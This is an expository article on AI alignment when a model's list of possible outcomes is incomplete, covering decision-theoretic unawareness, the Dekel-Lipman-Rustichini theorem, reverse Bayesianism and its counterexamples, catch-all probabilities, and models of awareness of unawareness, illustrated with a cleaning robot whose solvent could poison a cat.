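# AI alignment proposals when the space of outcomes is unknown

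## Unknown outcomes and uncertain outcomes

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Researchers often state an alignment proposal as a mathematical model with a list of actions the system can take, a list of possible outcomes, and a rule for choosing an action. Such a model can handle uncertainty, which here means not knowing which of the listed possibilities is true. It cannot account for a possibility missing from the list, because that possibility has no assigned probability or value. Economists and computer scientists use the term "unawareness" for the lack of any representation of a possibility.

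The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count someone as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision without further evidence or reflection. They deliberately define the term broadly, so that unawareness includes both early industrialists, who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect, and a person who forgets to consider health when choosing a career. Unawareness need not lead to a bad choice. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the alternative was imported coal. Steele and Stefánsson think the decision was arguably right, although the people who made it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it.

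### The robot and the solvent

Decision theory breaks a choice into acts, states and outcomes. An act is an option open to the decision maker, a state is a way the world might be that affects the result, and an outcome is what an act produces in a given state. Suppose a cleaning robot can use soap or solvent on a stained floor. Its designer does not know what made the stain, but believes that solvent removes every stain that soap does and some others.

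| | Both remove the stain (0.7) | Only solvent removes it (0.2) | Neither removes it (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use soap | clean | dirty | dirty |
| Use solvent | clean | clean | dirty |

The numbers in the top row are probabilities, which measure how likely each state is and sum to 1. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is; here "clean" has utility 1 and "dirty" has utility 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

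$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Soap comes to 0.7 and solvent to 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so a robot that maximizes expected utility picks solvent.

The household has a cat, and solvent fumes poison it. The table has no entry for cats. If the household would count a poisoned cat as a loss of 10, on the scale where a clean floor is worth 1, then solvent is really worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, soap is worth 0.7, and leaving the stain alone is worth 0. The robot should rank soap first, doing nothing second and solvent last.

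No probabilities over "clean" and "dirty" produce that ranking. Let *p* be the probability that solvent cleans the floor. The model's expected utility for solvent is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, which cannot fall below 0, so solvent never ranks below doing nothing. The designer could push solvent below soap by entering a false figure such as 0.5, but the floor would still come clean nine times in ten, and a robot that learns from its results would drift back to 0.9. Until then, it would also avoid solvent in an empty garage, where solvent is the better choice. Changing the utilities of the two outcomes does not help either. Soap and solvent each give some mixture of "clean" and "dirty", while doing nothing gives "dirty" for certain, so soap cannot rank above doing nothing while solvent ranks below it. To produce that ranking, the model needs another outcome besides "clean" and "dirty".

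Standard decision theory mostly takes the list of possible states and outcomes as given. According to Steele and Stefánsson, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of the 1940s let utilities differ from person to person but treated probabilities as objective. In 1954, Savage made probabilities personal too, but he still took the states and outcomes as given. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2014) points out that a prior probability expresses ignorance only about which event on a given list will occur. It therefore doesn't cover surprises, which can happen only if the list is incomplete.

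### Low probability, zero probability and wrong values

If the model includes the cat, and *q* is the probability that the fumes poison it, solvent is worth 0.9 − 10*q*, so soap is better whenever *q* is above 0.02. A designer who sets *q* at 0.01 is aware of the danger but judges it too small to change the choice. She may be badly wrong about the number, but evidence about fumes can correct it. If she has only a range for *q*, say 1 to 5 percent, the calculation doesn't determine whether soap or solvent is better. Economists call this ambiguity and often model it with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, as Svetlova and van Elst describe, but the list of states is still complete.

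A probability of zero is harder to tell apart from unawareness, since a designer who sets *q* at 0 ignores the danger as completely as one who never thought of the cat. Schipper's *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) distinguishes the two cases by people's attitudes to bets. An event is null for a person if changing what an option pays in that event never changes her preferences. For the designer with *q* = 0, "the fumes poison the cat" is null, but "the cat stays healthy" is not, because she would take a bet that pays out on it. For a person unaware of the possibility, both events are null. Schipper proves that this pattern coincides with unawareness as logicians define it. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020), an experimental study of how people react to surprises, also classes someone who contemplates a state and gives it zero probability as aware.

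A wrong utility is also a different fault from a missing outcome. The robot's model might list "cat poisoned" with the correct probability but a utility of 0, because the designer never gave it a negative value. The robot would predict the harm accurately and go ahead anyway. Anyone who inspected the model could find and correct that utility, but they couldn't do so in the original table, which has no entry for the outcome.

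### Which part is missing, and from whose model

Many of the proposals for safe AI use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) define in much the same way. At each step the environment is in some state *s* and the agent takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on *s* and *a*, and the agent receives a number, the reward *r*(*s*, *a*). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function gives the total reward to expect from following π onward from *s*:

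$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\right]$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Several safety proposals limit how far a policy may stray from a trusted one, often using the KL divergence, $\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, which measures how much one probability distribution *P* differs from another, *Q*.

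In a Markov decision process, "state" means the situation at one moment, which the agent may see in full, whereas in the decision table it meant an unknown fact about the stain. An agent that sees only part of the state faces uncertainty, because the hidden part is still on the list of possibilities and can have a probability.

Gaps can occur in the states, the actions, the features or the world model. If the robot's states describe the floor but leave out the air and the cat, then a room with a healthy cat and a room with a poisoned one are the same state. The robot's set of actions may leave out opening the window. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) studies learners that start out unaware of some of their actions or parts of their state. A feature, meaning a measured property used to calculate a reward, may be missing even though the machine has the data.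 For example, the robot's camera may record the cat while the reward depends only on the stain. The gap may also be in the world model, the machine's account of what causes what. The robot could track both fumes and cats but have no hypothesis in which one affects the other.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives a human example of a gap in the world model. A governor in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras. The scheme worked for a while, until local people began to breed snakes for the money and many of the snakes escaped. The governor knew about snakes, money and people, but he did not see that the bounty could lead people to breed snakes. Halpern and colleagues suggest reading such neglect of a cause as unawareness of the variable, or at least of its relevance.

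It also matters who is unaware of an outcome. An AI system has a designer and often an overseer who watches and corrects it, and the designer, the overseer and the system can be unaware of different things. If the designer knows about the cat and the robot does not, the designer can add the cat to the robot's model. If only the overseer knows, the robot might learn by asking, as long as it can use an answer about something its model does not contain. A large language model may have learned the dangers of solvent from its training text while its overseer has never heard of them, so the overseer has no reason to ask. If none of them has thought of the danger, nobody will notice it until the cat gets sick.

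### Expansion, refinement and realizability

Awareness growth is the addition of possibilities to a model. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate its two pure forms, expansion and refinement, with a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat. At first she considers only two possibilities, that her rent will rise and that it won't. Then she realizes that the landlord might sell. This is expansion, because the new possibility is incompatible with both old ones. Later she hears that interest rates might go up. This is refinement, because each old possibility splits into one with higher rates and one without. To distinguish the two forms formally, they describe each possibility by the basic statements that are true in it. Expansion adds possibilities without making any description longer, while refinement lengthens descriptions.

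The same discovery can count as a refinement or an expansion, depending on what the old entries meant. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a conservationist who releases a moth to eat an invasive cactus and overlooks the chance that the moth will become a pest itself. The discovery refines her original possibilities if they left that open, and expands them if she had tacitly assumed a harmless moth. In the solvent example, if "clean" means only that the stain is gone, it splits into "clean, cat healthy" and "clean, cat poisoned", and the old probability of 0.9 has to be divided between them. If the designer meant "clean, and everything else as before", the poisoned cat falls outside both old entries, and their probabilities must shrink to make room for it. One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is that the old probabilities should keep their ratios as they shrink.

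A modeller can turn every expansion into a refinement by adding a catch-all, a "none of the above" entry that later discoveries split up. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this works as a general account of unawareness, because a person can't understand "all other ways the world might be" without some grasp of the complete set from which her own list is subtracted, and she lacks that grasp. They accept a more modest catch-all for someone who suspects that she has left something out.

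Machine learning researchers call this the problem of realizability. Realizability is the assumption that a learner's hypothesis space, the set of world models or reward functions it can consider, contains the truth. In Bayesian terms, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes it as the assumption that the learner's prior gives the true environment at least some probability. Some guarantees hold without this assumption. Under logarithmic loss, a Bayesian learner's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis *h* in its set by at most −log π(*h*), where π(*h*) is the prior probability of *h*. But the learner's beliefs may never settle. Suppose that a coin is fair and the learner considers only two hypotheses, a ¼ chance of heads and a ¾ chance. Each head triples the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail cuts them to a third, so the learner keeps switching between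 near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other. Demski and Garrabrant add that estimates of averages and of hidden quantities can be badly off, and that the learner may fail to identify what causes what.

Even a very large hypothesis space can leave out the true environment. AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learner, assigns some probability to every environment in a vast class of computable ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is not itself computable in the required sense, so an environment containing a second AIXI lies outside the first one's class. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the same problem when AIXI models its own actions along with its observations.

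A learner cannot always tell from its data whether its hypotheses include the truth. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) proves this with a learner whose only hypothesis is that the label has an expected value of ½ for every input. The hypothesis is true if the labels are coin flips, and false if a fixed rule, itself drawn at random, determines them. If the set of possible inputs is large enough, the sample almost never contains the same input twice, so the two cases look alike and no algorithm can tell whether the hypothesis is true much better than by guessing.

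Feedback may seem to confirm a faulty model. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual every morning to make the sun rise. The tribe has never skipped a day, so it has never seen evidence against its theory. A robot that inspects only floors is in the same position, because it expects solvent to work nine times in ten and solvent works that often.

### What each kind of evidence can show

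One kind of evidence on how alignment proposals cope with unawareness is proof from axioms. The axioms state conditions on consistent belief or choice, and a proof shows what anyone who accepts them must also accept. Axioms cannot identify the outcomes an agent is unaware of, and they are hard to test against behaviour. Schipper notes that a full test of his own conditions might need a subject who is unaware of two events, then aware of only the first, then aware of only the second. The subject would have to forget the first event on request. Offering a bet on an event may also make the subject aware of it.

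A worked example, such as the solvent example, can refute the claim that a method is always safe, but it doesn't show how often the failure occurs. A theorem covers every case within its assumptions, so it is the strongest evidence available for a fixed set of states, actions or hypotheses. Many of the theorems assume realizability, and the coin-flip construction above shows that data cannot in general verify that assumption.

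Unknown outcomes are hard to study in experiments because an experimenter who deliberately leaves out an outcome knows what it is. Becker and colleagues say it is "virtually impossible to generate objectively unforeseeable events" in a laboratory. They tried to approximate such events with 344 participants, who watched 20 draws from an urn that held prizes of 80 and 190 tokens. The experimenters then produced a second urn with a new prize, worth 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others, and emptied it into the first. Ideally, the surprise would have been unannounced and affected pay immediately, but the team feared that this would amount to deception. Instead, some participants got no warning, while the others had money at stake immediately but knew that new prizes might appear. Before the surprise, participants on average gave no probability to prizes they had not seen, which suggests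 that the approximation was decent. However, the surprise was only another prize, so it differed less from the known outcomes than a poisoned cat differs from a dirty floor.

Simulations and user studies of AI systems have the same limit. A researcher can delete a feature from a reward learner and measure exactly how the learner goes wrong without it, but the researcher chose that feature, and usually chose one that is easy to name and score. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) observes that most evaluations of AI agents assume fully specified success criteria, while real tasks often depend on constraints that nobody states. Its own tests cover constraints that users leave unstated, which is an improvement, but someone still had to think of each constraint in order to score it.

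Only deployment produces outcomes that nobody had listed, and someone must still notice them and explain any harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that harmful outcomes cannot by themselves establish that a system was misaligned, and that the judgement should rest on intentions or other targets fixed beforehand. This is a fair warning against hindsight, but it is hard to apply to unforeseen outcomes, which a target written in advance will not mention. The sick cat shows that the robot's list was too short, but whether the robot departed from its designer's intention depends on what "clean" was supposed to mean.

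## Axioms for revising beliefs when new possibilities appear

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage distinguished the grand world, a complete description with every relevant detail, from the small worlds in which people reason. A single state of a small world lumps together many states of the grand world, and the results of a small-world outcome are still uncertain. The cleaning robot's table is a small world because its entry "clean" covers both a clean floor with a healthy cat and a clean floor with a poisoned one. Savage thought that people needed small worlds because nobody can plan for every contingency of a lifetime, but he admitted that he had no general criteria for choosing a good one.

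Savage builds a small world by merging states of the grand world. This fits a designer who knows about the fumes and leaves them out to save effort. A designer who has never thought of the fumes has only the small world, and she can't say which grand-world states each of its states combines. Later theorists asked whether a model with one fixed list of states can describe her at all, and how her probabilities should change when the list grows.

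### A theorem against one fixed list

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that unawareness can't be modelled as an extreme form of ignorance over a single complete list of states, with the fumes on the list but the robot knowing nothing about them. In their notation, Ω is the set of all states, and an event *E* is a set of states. *K*(*E*) is the set of states in which the agent knows that *E* has occurred, *U*(*E*) is the set of states in which she is unaware of *E*, and ¬ means "not".

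One example seems to capture unawareness. Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson is in a house with a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at intruding dogs. In state *a* a man breaks in, in state *b* a dog does, and in state *c* nobody does. Watson understands a bark or a howl, but in state *c* he doesn't realize that the silence rules out *a* and *b*, so he still considers all three states possible. He therefore doesn't know whether there is a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks the state might be *a*, in which he would know. Economists had taken this double lack of knowledge as a sign of unawareness.

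Dekel and colleagues then set three conditions that any reasonable notion of unawareness should meet:

- **Plausibility:** an agent who is unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that she does not know it. In symbols, *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*).
- **KU introspection:** an agent never knows that she is unaware of a specific event, so *KU*(*E*) = ∅.
- **AU introspection:** an agent who is unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of it, so *U*(*E*) ⊆ *UU*(*E*).

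Standard models also assume necessitation, *K*(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent always knows tautologies such as "the cat is poisoned or it isn't". Together these assumptions leave no room for unawareness:

$$U(E)\subseteq U(U(E))\subseteq \neg K\neg K(U(E))=\neg K(\Omega)=\varnothing$$

Suppose the robot is unaware of *E* in some state. By AU introspection, it is also unaware of the event *U*(*E*), so plausibility implies that it does not know that it does not know *U*(*E*). But by KU introspection, the robot does not know *U*(*E*) in any state, so "the robot does not know *U*(*E*)" is true in every state and is therefore the tautology Ω. The robot thus fails to know a tautology, which contradicts necessitation. Hence there is no state in which the robot is unaware of anything.

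Giving up only necessitation helps very little, because standard models also assume monotonicity, which means an agent who knows something knows whatever follows from it. Ω follows from every event, so an agent who doesn't know Ω can't know anything. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) therefore summarizes the result as a choice between an agent who is fully aware and one who is fully unaware.

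Watson violates AU introspection. He is unaware of the human intruder only in state *c*, yet he is aware of the event {*c*}, so he is aware of his own unawareness of the intruder. Dekel and colleagues accept that someone may suspect she is missing something, but they find it unreasonable that she could be aware of exactly which event she is missing.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the impossibility by using several state spaces, some richer than others. In the solvent example, a poor space would describe only the floor and a richer one the floor and the cat, with a map from each rich state to the poor state that agrees with it about the floor. The true state can lie in the rich space while the robot reasons in the poor one. "The cat is poisoned or it isn't" has no counterpart in the poor space, so the robot doesn't know it, and the last step of the 1998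 proof fails. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) escapes the theorem by only slightly weakening one key axiom. Unawareness can therefore be modelled, but whoever writes the model must already be able to describe the richer space, which a designer as unaware as her robot cannot do.

### Reverse Bayesianism

When an agent learns that some states are false, Bayes' rule removes them and scales up the probabilities of the rest, keeping their ratios the same. *"Reverse Bayesianism": A Choice-Based Theory of Growing Awareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that the ratios also stay the same when new states are added and the old probabilities shrink to make room.

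Karni and Vierø do not take the list of states as given. They build it from the acts and consequences that the agent has thought of, and define a state as a full specification of which consequence each act would have. With two acts and two consequences there are 2 × 2 = 4 states:

| | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use soap | clean | clean | dirty | dirty |
| Use solvent | clean | dirty | clean | dirty |

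The robot's original table had only three states, because its designer believed that solvent removes every stain that soap does. In this framework *s*₂ is still conceivable, but the designer gives it probability 0.

If the designer discovers a third consequence, "cat poisoned", each act can have three results. This expands the list of states to 3 × 3 = 9, made up of the four old states and five new ones. If she instead discovers a third act, such as using steam, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. This refines the list, because each old state splits in two according to whether steam would clean the floor.

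Let π be the agent's probabilities before the discovery and π* her probabilities afterwards. For any two old states *s* and *s*′ with positive probability, Karni and Vierø's rule for a new consequence is

$$\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')}=\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s')}$$

A new act splits each old state into a set of finer states, and the same equation holds with these sets in place of the old states. Together, the sets include every state on the new list, so their probabilities must sum to 1 and each set keeps the probability of its old state.

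Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice. The agent maximizes expected utility both before and after the discovery. If two acts have the same results as each other in every new state, an axiom called awareness consistency requires the agent to rank them as she ranked their counterparts before the discovery. The new states add the same amount to the expected utility of both acts, so the ranking depends only on the relative probabilities of the old states. Since this holds for every such pair of acts, those relative probabilities cannot change. The step is valid, but it assumes that the agent learns nothing about the old states from the discovery.

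Suppose that two possibilities have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and that the agent gives a new possibility 0.2. The old possibilities share the remaining 0.8, so they fall to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Their ratio is 1.5 before and after. The rule does not determine the new possibility's probability, because the ratio would also be 1.5 if the new possibility received 0.5, leaving 0.3 and 0.2, or 0.01, leaving 0.594 and 0.396.

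Karni and Vierø admit that this may look like a serious limitation, but reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't specify where an agent's first probabilities come from either. The comparison is fair, but the best action often depends on the missing probability. Solvent is the better choice only if the risk to the cat is below about 2 percent. Two robots that assign the newly discovered danger probabilities of 1 percent and 3 percent can both follow the rule perfectly, but only the second will switch to soap.

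The same paper covers connections that an agent could have conceived of but thought impossible. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from 0, so someone who had ruled out such a link could not use the rule to learn of it. Karni and Vierø give the new link a positive probability and reduce all the others in proportion, but again they don't determine how large the new probability should be.

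A discovery can also show that some of the old states are impossible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, imagine an injured athlete who thinks that a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month, and that without it he cannot compete until next year. He then learns that the drug is so addictive that taking it rules out competing next month and may end his career. The generalized rule preserves probability ratios only among the old states that survive, so it constrains new beliefs least when a discovery overturns most of what the agent believed. In this example, the only old state that survives is the one in which he competes next year whether or not he takes the drug, so there is no ratio to preserve.

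### Counterexamples

Philosophers have asked whether the ratio rule holds beyond Karni and Vierø's carefully constructed states. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that it fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. Suppose your partner said she would be working this evening, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. It is reasonable to become less confident that they are having an affair relative to their being just warm friends, but this changes the ratio between two old possibilities, which the rule forbids.

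Refinement can have the same effect. In another of their examples, a filmgoer wonders whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, then realizes that its language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which she associates with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. Similarly, in the solvent example, a designer who learns that the solvent gives off toxic fumes may infer that it is strong and become more confident that it will remove a stubborn stain.

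A defender of the ratio rule could say that in such cases the agent first becomes aware of new possibilities, which preserves the ratios, and then separately learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc, because nothing happens between the two steps to explain the second. They also consider a weaker principle, on which the agent's new probabilities, conditional on the set of possibilities she used to consider, equal her old ones. In a refinement, that set covers the whole new list, so the weaker principle reduces to the ratio rule and fails too.

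Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, found a different problem. In the paper's example, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give the landlord and Bob probability 0.5 each. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then you realize there may be another tenant. If you keep all the old probability ratios, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must remain equally probable. But "a tenant" now covers both Bob and the other tenant, so the two can be equal only if the other tenant gets probability 0.

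Steele and Stefánsson's restricted rule, which Mahtani takes from a 2019 version of their paper, handles this case although they did not design it for such cases. It preserves the ratio of *A* to *B* only if the discovery is "evidentially irrelevant" to the comparison. Let *N* be the statement that at least one of the newly noticed propositions is true, and let *P* and *P*⁺ be the old and new probabilities. The discovery is irrelevant if

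$$P^+(A\mid N)=P^+(B\mid N)=0\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{P^+(A\mid N)}{P^+(B\mid N)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Here *N* is "the other tenant is singing". It excludes both Bob and the landlord, so these two must stay equally probable. The probability of "a tenant" may rise, because *N* is compatible with it. If the other tenant gets 0.1, Bob and the landlord fall to 0.45 each and "a tenant" rises to 0.55, which seems right.

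Mahtani then describes a case with the same structure in which this answer is wrong. You are about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads takes the place of the landlord, the lion takes the place of Bob, and tails takes the place of "a tenant". With 0.1 for Stonehenge, the restricted rule gives:

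| | Before | Restricted rule | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Tails with Stonehenge | not listed | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Learning of a new possible engraving should not make you more confident that a fair coin will land tails. Because the two cases are formally identical but need different answers, Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule can get both right. Mahtani suggests that the difference lies outside the listed probabilities, in the attitude you were already disposed to take towards the possibility before you consciously considered it. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared housing would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished, even if neither had ever thought about another tenant. This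 is plausible for people, but it would help a machine only if the system stored such dispositions outside its explicit list of possibilities, and the robot in the solvent example does not.

Karni and Vierø apply the ratio rule only to the most specific possibilities on the old list. This blocks Mahtani's examples, because "a tenant" and "Bob" can't both be on such a list. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, offers a counterexample to this version too. You know nothing about your friend Jan's politics, so you give 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and you reassign 1/4 to each of the four positions, as you would have if you had known of all four at the start. Liberal is now twice as probable as centrist. This example is less convincing than Mahtani's, since it depends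 on spreading probability evenly over whatever categories are on the list. A robot that did the same could become more confident that a floor is clean just because its designer had divided "clean" into more categories.

Pettigrew's more important result is that six arguments for using Bayes' rule on new evidence support three different rules when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities. One rule allows any revision. Another forbids any change to old probabilities, which would leave no probability for a new possibility. The third falls between these and requires present probabilities to be an average of the ones the agent might later adopt. An agent who breaks this third rule will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

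The averaging requirement excludes very few plans. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You plan to lower your probability that Jan is on the left to 5/12 if you learn of a distinction within the left, and to raise it to 7/12 if you learn of one within the right. The plan has no rationale, but it meets the requirement because the two probabilities average to 1/2. Pettigrew infers that rationality constrains responses to new awareness much less than responses to new evidence.

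Even a small doubt about one's original probabilities can break the ratio rule, as Schipper (2025) shows in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*. Suppose an agent is 90 percent confident in one set of probabilities and 10 percent confident in another, and always acts on the set she trusts most. After a discovery, the first set might have ten possible successors, because the rule doesn't fix the new possibility's probability, and each successor would get 9 percent. If the second set has only one successor, it keeps the full 10 percent, so the agent switches to it and the old ratios change. The ratios would survive if she averaged the sets instead of acting on only one.

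### Probability for "none of the above"

An agent who had reserved some probability for unknown possibilities would not have to lower the probabilities of the known ones. She might start with 0.48 and 0.32 on two known possibilities and 0.2 on a catch-all. When a new possibility appears, she splits the 0.2, perhaps into 0.15 for the new possibility and 0.05 for whatever is still missing, and leaves the other two probabilities unchanged.

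De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that every growth in awareness is a refinement, in which the agent learns to tell apart possibilities she used to lump together, and that orthodox Bayesianism already works this way. On the orthodox view, the full space contains everything possible, whether or not the agent has thought of it, and it never grows. An agent who has a credence (a degree of belief) in some propositions must also have one in their negations. Someone who thinks that a wrapped book may be a novel or a poetry collection must therefore have a credence in its being neither, even if she has never heard of short stories. When she does hear of them, "neither" splits into short stories and the rest.

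Critics object that there is no principled way to decide how much credence a catch-all should get. De Canson quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon on its "utter intractability". New evidence *e* makes the problem worse, because Bayes' rule for a catch-all *C* is

$$P(C\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(e)}$$

and *P*(*e* | *C*) is the probability of the evidence if something unlisted is true. Physicists at the end of the nineteenth century could work out what each existing theory predicted, but they could not do so for theories that nobody had formulated.

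De Canson replies that an agent can have evidence about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. If the book comes from a lover of experimental literature, it is probably neither a novel nor a poetry collection. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed has reason to expect the current ones to fail too. Ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. A layperson would find it no easier to weigh supersymmetry against quantum gravity than to weigh either against "some other theory".

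These replies show that a catch-all can have a reasonable probability when there is a track record to learn from, such as a friend's taste or the history of physics, but a new kind of robot in a new kind of home has no such record. The catch-all's probability also limits how much a new possibility can receive until new evidence arrives, so a designer who sets aside 0.001 for surprises can't give the fumes more than that when she first thinks of them. She still has to choose a number without much basis, but she has to do it before the discovery instead of after.

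A catch-all distinguishes Mahtani's two cases if the agent puts it in the right place. A guest who had reserved 0.1 for "some other singer" would have given the landlord and Bob 0.45 each from the start. In the coin case, the reserve should be part of the probability of tails, as "some other engraving", so heads stays at 0.5. But to place the reserves correctly, the agent must already have some idea of where her list of possibilities is incomplete.

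Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can grasp the complete set of possibilities that a universal catch-all needs, though they concede that people can have credences in quite abstract propositions. They deny that rationality always requires a catch-all. After reviewing the dispute, Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, similarly concludes that an agent may include a catch-all, preferably without a definite probability, but that the arguments that she must always do so fail. Leaving the probability open is honest, but a robot that has to act then has nothing to calculate with, and it would also need a utility for the catch-all.

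### An experimental test

In two preregistered experiments with unforeseen events, Becker and colleagues tested whether people follow the ratio rule. Under this rule, a participant who thought one outcome twice as likely as another should still think so after a new outcome appears, however likely she considers the new one. Participants did not systematically deviate from this pattern.

The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), limits this result to surprises after which the new world still contains elements of the old one. Such a surprise may give a participant no information about the relative likelihood of the old possibilities, whereas the surprise party and the athlete's addictive drug bear directly on it. The result is also only that participants did not deviate systematically from the old ratios, which is weaker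 evidence than showing that each person kept them.

When a regime change was possible, meaning the old world might have been replaced altogether, participants eventually gave up their old model for a completely different view of the uncertainty they faced.

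## Models of choice for an agent that knows possibilities are missing

The ratio rule applies after a discovery. Before a discovery, the designer of the cleaning robot may suspect that her list of outcomes is incomplete but be unable to name what is missing. Economists call this awareness of unawareness. To act on the suspicion, she needs some idea of how likely a surprise is and how good or bad it would be.

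### A probability and a utility for the unknown

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add a catch-all consequence *x* to the framework they had used for reverse Bayesianism. As before, a state specifies the consequence of every action. In their example, a patient chooses between an old medication and a newly approved one. Each can succeed, fail or have an effect that nobody has imagined, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states:

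| | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₆ | *s*₇ | *s*₈ | *s*₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old medication | success | failure | success | failure | *x* | *x* | success | failure | *x* |
| New medication | success | success | failure | failure | success | failure | *x* | *x* | *x* |

Doctors have prescribed the old medication for years, so the patient assigns probability 0 to the three states in which its effect is unknown. Suppose that *s*₁ to *s*₄ have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, that *s*₇ has 0.08 and *s*₈ has 0.02, and that success has utility 1 and failure 0. The old medication then has expected utility 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.68. The new one has 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1*u*(*x*), where *u*(*x*) is the utility of the unknown, so the patient should prefer the old one if *u*(*x*) is below −0.2. The 2013 framework includes only the first four states. If their probabilities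 keep the same ratios, the expected utilities are 0.67 for the old medication and 0.78 for the new, so the framework recommends the new one to every patient, however low her *u*(*x*) is.

Economists infer utilities from choices between bets, but a bet whose prize is an unimaginable consequence can be settled only if such a consequence turns up. Karni and Vierø therefore let an act yield this unknown consequence, *x*, only in states where at least one of the actions produces something new. From seven axioms on choices among such acts, they derive a unique probability for each state and a utility for *x*. This utility, *u*(*x*), is high if the agent is excited about the unknown and low if the agent fears it.

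The framework also suggests a way to detect awareness of unawareness. With the numbers above and *u*(*x*) = −1, the patient would bet that the new medication is more likely to succeed (0.70 against 0.68), but she would take the old one because the new one is worth only 0.6. These two choices would make no sense together if she believed that success and failure were the only possible results.

After a discovery, the ratio rule holds among the states that the agent could already describe in full, and separately among those that contained *x*, each of which splits into finer states. The total probability of further surprises may fall, rise or stay the same. Karni and Vierø say that each newly explored region of the Earth left less to explore, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA made people realize how much more they didn't know. In the catch-all example with probabilities of 0.48,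 0.32 and 0.2, the agent took the new possibility's 0.15 out of the 0.2, which makes sense if she thinks that little remains to be found. If she still expects surprises with probability 0.2, the 0.48 and 0.32 must fall to 0.39 and 0.26. The axioms permit both responses, so they don't determine how she should revise the probability of further surprises after a discovery.

### Different attitudes to different unknowns

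Karni and Vierø give every unknown consequence the same utility, whichever action produces it. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, objects that people expect different surprises from different actions. Someone might expect good surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology and bad ones from artificial intelligence in warfare. Surprises in medicine can also be good. Researchers testing sildenafil as a treatment for angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, noticed that it caused erections, and it was later sold as Viagra.

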